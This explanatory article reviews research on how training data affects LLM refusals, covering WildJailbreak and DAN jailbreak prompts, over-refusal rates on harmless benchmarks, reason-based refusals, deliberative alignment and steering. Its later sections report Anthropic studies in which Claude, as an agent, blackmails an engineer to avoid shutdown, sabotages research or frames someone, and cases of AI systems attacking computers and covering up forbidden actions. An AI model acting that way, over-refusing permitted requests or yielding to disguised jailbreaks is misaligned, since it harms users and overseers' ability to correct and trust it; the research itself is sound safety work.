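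A comparison mixture, which combined the general examples with older public safety data that included DAN prompts, shows the effect of coverage even more clearly. The model then answered 27.3 per cent of the DAN test prompts, down from 66.0, but the share of HarmBench prompts it answered rose from 59.1 to 66.0 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suspect that many replies in the older data were poor examples to imitate, because the data's creators had marked them only as better than an alternative.

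The DAN column is the fairest test of the WildJailbreak data because the disguised test requests, unlike the DAN prompts, came from the same process as the training data. Training on both kinds of harmful request led to fewer harmful answers to DAN prompts (36.7 per cent) than training on either alone (49.3 and 44.3). But it also meant using more safety examples, and the number of examples matters. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that 2,000 safety examples helped a lot, but they needed up to 60,000 to reach their target of over 95 per cent satisfactory responses.

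Three of the mixtures contain two kinds of example each, and they were the same size if Jiang and colleagues used 50,000 of each kind throughout. Comparing them partly separates the effect of variety from the effect of amount. On DAN prompts, the mixture that paired disguised harmful requests with disguised harmless ones did best, at 16.0 per cent. The mixture with the most varied harmful requests, both plain and disguised, came second.

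More recent experiments have varied the training data while holding its amount fixed. More varied wording made Karne's guard model catch far more indirect harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones. In the experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues, broad training prevented more harm than narrow training. However, their broad data may have included the kinds of harm that the narrow data left out. If so, the comparison shows the value of training on a harm directly. On this evidence, varying the harmful requests mainly widens the range of requests that training covers. It can also teach a model to refuse the new forms of request themselves, whether or not the request is harmful.

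### Harmless counterparts

When training paired WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests with disguised harmless ones, the refusal rate for disguised harmless requests fell from 54.8 to 2.8 per cent. Without the harmless examples, the disguise alone had been enough to predict a refusal, much as indirect phrasing was for Karne's guard model.

The counterparts also made the model safer on prompts from other sources, although they contained no refusals. Adding them to the disguised data cut harmful answers from 44.3 to 16.0 per cent on DAN prompts and from 32.1 to 20.8 per cent on HarmBench. Adding them to the plain data, or to the plain and disguised data combined, also lowered both rates.

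A likely explanation is that a model trained only on disguised harmful requests learns to recognise those disguises and has little need to use the content of the request, so a jailbreak in another style gets through. Once harmless prompts share the disguises, the model can fit its training data only by using the content. If so, adding the harmless prompts strengthened the link between harm and refusal, at least for harms that the model could already recognise.

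Two facts complicate this explanation. The mixtures with counterparts contained more data overall, and adding counterparts lowered refusals by 2 to 7 percentage points on XSTest's harmful prompts, which are plainly worded. The data built from refusal triggers had a similar effect.

The range of the counterparts probably matters too. The political pairs used by López-Ávila and colleagues improved the model's judgement on politics and almost nowhere else, so they seem to have widened the training's coverage. WildJailbreak's counterparts covered thousands of tricks, which left the model fewer superficial cues to rely on.

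None of these results shows that counterparts improve the model's concept of harm. The best evidence that they do is the rise in harm readings inside Karne's guard model, but most of the requests used in that test came from the model's training data. A guard model also doesn't refuse requests, so the result can't show whether the harm reading is linked to refusal.

### Reasons without the apology

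A typical refusal has a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim separated the two to find out which part causes over-refusal. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Only the replies to the harmful requests changed between versions.

The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training. MaliciousInstruct is another collection of harmful requests.

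| Reply to harmful training requests | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Reason only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reason that doesn't name the act | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |
| Reason that names the act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

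Without the stock refusal, the model answered 71 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 39 per cent. Reasons helped most when they named what the user had asked for, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "this kind of behaviour". Mistral-7B improved similarly, from 49 per cent to 75 per cent with reasons alone and to 83 per cent with reasons that named the act.

Safety fell slightly on MaliciousInstruct, where compliance rose from 2 to 6 per cent in Llama and from 0 to 6 per cent in Mistral. On four harder benchmarks, including HarmBench and WildJailbreak, the average rate of harmful answers barely changed. In Llama it was 20 per cent with reasons alone and 21 per cent with both parts, and in Mistral it was 15 and 16 per cent respectively.

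Counting apologies would have missed many of these refusals. When asked how to blow up a house, for example, the model trained on reasons replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous but didn't say that it couldn't help. Kim and Kim therefore used a language model to judge the answers, and people agreed closely with its ratings of answers to harmless prompts.

#### Why a fixed opening causes trouble

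The words of the apology are only part of the problem. Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!", followed by the reason. The model then answered only 44 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, almost as few as with the apology. When they used 15 different refusal sentences instead of one, it answered 55 per cent.

The formula for how training on one request affects another suggests why. When every refusal opens with the same words, each harmful example raises the probability of the same first token, so the effects of words and phrasing that the requests share add up. Reasons start with different words depending on the request, which spreads the training over many tokens.

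Kim and Kim tested whether the stock refusal becomes tied to particular words by adding it only to replies where the request contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent. When it was "money", the share of "money" questions answered fell from 60 to 36 per cent.

Kim and Kim describe the effect on the other words as small, but "money" is an exception. The model answered only 42 per cent of "money" questions even when the refusals were attached to one of the other four words. About three-quarters of the fall for "money" therefore did not depend on pairing that word with an apology. The test used 50 questions per word, so the fall for "kill", from 82 to 76 per cent, amounts to three questions.

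#### A better concept or a better link?

An experiment by Kim and Kim helps to answer this, though it involved no training. They put five sample exchanges in the prompt of the base Llama model, two of which showed how to handle a harmful request. When those two gave a stock refusal and a reason, the model answered 52 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts. When they gave only reasons, it answered 81 per cent, while its compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 4 to 6 per cent.

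The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the samples could not have taught it a lasting new concept of harm. It could already tell most of these requests apart, but the stock refusal kept it from acting on the difference. Training on reasons probably also makes refusal depend more on distinctions the model already makes. If it had improved the model's concept of harm, it should also have helped with disguised harmful requests, but reasons alone made almost no difference there.

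### Reasoning before the answer

Developers can also train a model to reason about a request before deciding whether to refuse it. In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method for training reasoning models to consult written safety policies in their chain of thought. A model first answers requests with the relevant policy in its prompt. Developers keep the responses that apply the policy well, remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers. During later reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy scores the answers.

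OpenAI reported that the benefits extended to kinds of prompt left out of the training, including other languages and encodings. Ordinary refusal training often fails to transfer this way. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can restate an encoded request in plain words before judging it. Its refusals would then be more closely tied to what it understands. But this training ties refusal to a policy rather than to harm itself, so the model could apply a ban on harmless pension advice as faithfully as a ban on helping poisoners.

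*Beyond Shallow Alignment* tests a simpler form of training on reasoning, without a policy document or reinforcement learning. It compares three ways of training three base models: imitating sample answers, imitating answers that begin with reasoning written by GPT-4o about whether the request is safe, and a form of preference training called ORPO.

The table gives percentages. The StrongREJECT prompts included direct requests, role-play and simple encodings.

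| Model and training | Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers on StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sample answers | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference training | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sample answers | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, answers with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
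| Gemma 2 9B, preference training | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, sample answers | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, answers with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference training | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Adding reasoning reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers on StrongREJECT in all three models, as we would expect if refusal had come to depend more on harm. But the models still gave unsafe answers to more than a third of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. They may have reasoned to the wrong conclusion about these requests, or not recognised the harm at all.

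Some of the drop in over-refusal could be a counting error, because the count relied on stock phrases and a model that has learned to explain itself may refuse in other words. This matters most for Gemma, whose refusals of harmless prompts fell to 0.8 per cent. Training with reasoning may also have made Gemma less accurate. On 200 general-knowledge questions, it was right 40 to 44 per cent of the time after that training, and 53 to 55 per cent after training on sample answers alone.

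Preference training produced the lowest rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, though it refused about a third of the harmless XSTest prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this method needs pairs of answers and so used a different dataset. It used 11,179 prompts from the BeaverTails safety collection, while the other two methods used 4,000 prompts from that collection and 16,000 ordinary ones. Its lower rate of unsafe answers could therefore reflect wider coverage of safety prompts.

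#### Different refusal mechanisms

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* also compares how the trained models produce refusals. In all three models, training on sample answers and preference training produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the first two directions were strongest in the middle layers, while the one from training with reasoning grew gradually stronger through the network.

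The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the model that mattered most. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the result changes. After Llama trained on sample answers, the largest effect came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a block in the last few layers, which promoted refusal. This type of block processes each token separately.

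So the form of the training data changes how a model refuses as well as how often. But the new mechanism may not respond to harm itself, because the researchers identified it using ordinary sets of harmful and harmless prompts rather than matched pairs.

Their steering results are tentative evidence that the weak point is the link between distinguishing harmful prompts and refusing them. They tried pushing models towards refusal in two places: the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, and the layers with the greatest direct effect on refusal. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering the first set of layers reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak by 18.8 percentage points, while steering the second reduced them by only 5.8. Apparently, strengthening the signal where the model distinguishes the prompts was enough for later layers to act on it. The gap was even larger in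 Qwen trained on sample answers, at 28.2 versus 10.8 points, so the pattern doesn't depend on training with reasoning.

### Advice, principles and stories

Reasons may matter even more when a model must choose its own actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this with fictional scenarios in which Claude works as an agent and can reach its goal by acting unethically. In one, it can avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The scenarios test Claude's own conduct more than its refusals of users, but they raise the same question about how far training on examples carries over to new situations.

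Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious correction, which was to train on similar scenarios. They generated thousands of them and kept only the responses in which Claude behaved well. For a second dataset, they added instructions that led Claude to discuss its ethical reasons in its responses, then removed those instructions before training. A third dataset contained no such scenarios, only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

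| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1 |

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very like the test, reduced misbehaviour by only about a third. Examples that showed the same restraint but also included an explanation for it worked much better. The amount of data doesn't account for the difference, because the results were similar when they cut each dataset in the comparison to 8,000 conversations.

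Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar scenarios, with less than a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also generalised better, doing best overall in a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar scenarios improved the score on those scenarios without a matching improvement in the audit, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

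After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. The training's success therefore depended on the quality of the reasons in the advice, and perhaps on the particular values they expressed, as well as on the unfamiliar setting.

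Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised this advice using the constitution as a guide, so it must already have been able to recognize what was wrong with blackmail, at least when a prompt pointed it to the right principle. The training seems to have made it act on that understanding without the prompt. If so, the training strengthened the link between recognizing harm and avoiding it, whereas training on similar scenarios mostly widened the range of situations in which the model behaved well.

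#### Changing what the model expects of itself

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models, before any chat training, on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

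This comes closer to changing a concept, though the concept is the model's idea of how an AI behaves rather than its idea of harm. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs in pretraining. In one test, Claude misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its safety training had become tied partly to a name, a cue as superficial as an alarming word.

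More varied training also helped. The company's existing training on harmful requests consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools, which Claude never needed, and more varied background instructions. Misbehaviour in the agent scenarios then fell somewhat faster during training. Since the requests had not changed, the improvement seems to have come from the wider range of settings. The result also shows that training a model to handle harmful requests can affect how the model itself behaves.

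#### A less hopeful assessment

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey still listed recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

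The two accounts can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious kinds of training data generalized poorly, and they tested their better methods mainly on two older models and a limited set of scenarios. Their results show that some data can generalize much further than other data, but not that the best data generalizes far enough, and Lindsey's assessment suggests that it often doesn't.

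Lindsey also reports that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. This could weaken any method that works by teaching a model to give good reasons. A model might learn to write a sound explanation of why a request is harmful while something else determines whether it refuses. Many safe responses from Yong and Bach's retrained model, for example, still contained excuses for helping. Developers could test whether training on reasons has changed what refusal depends on by steering the harm reading before and after the training and comparing the effects on refusals.
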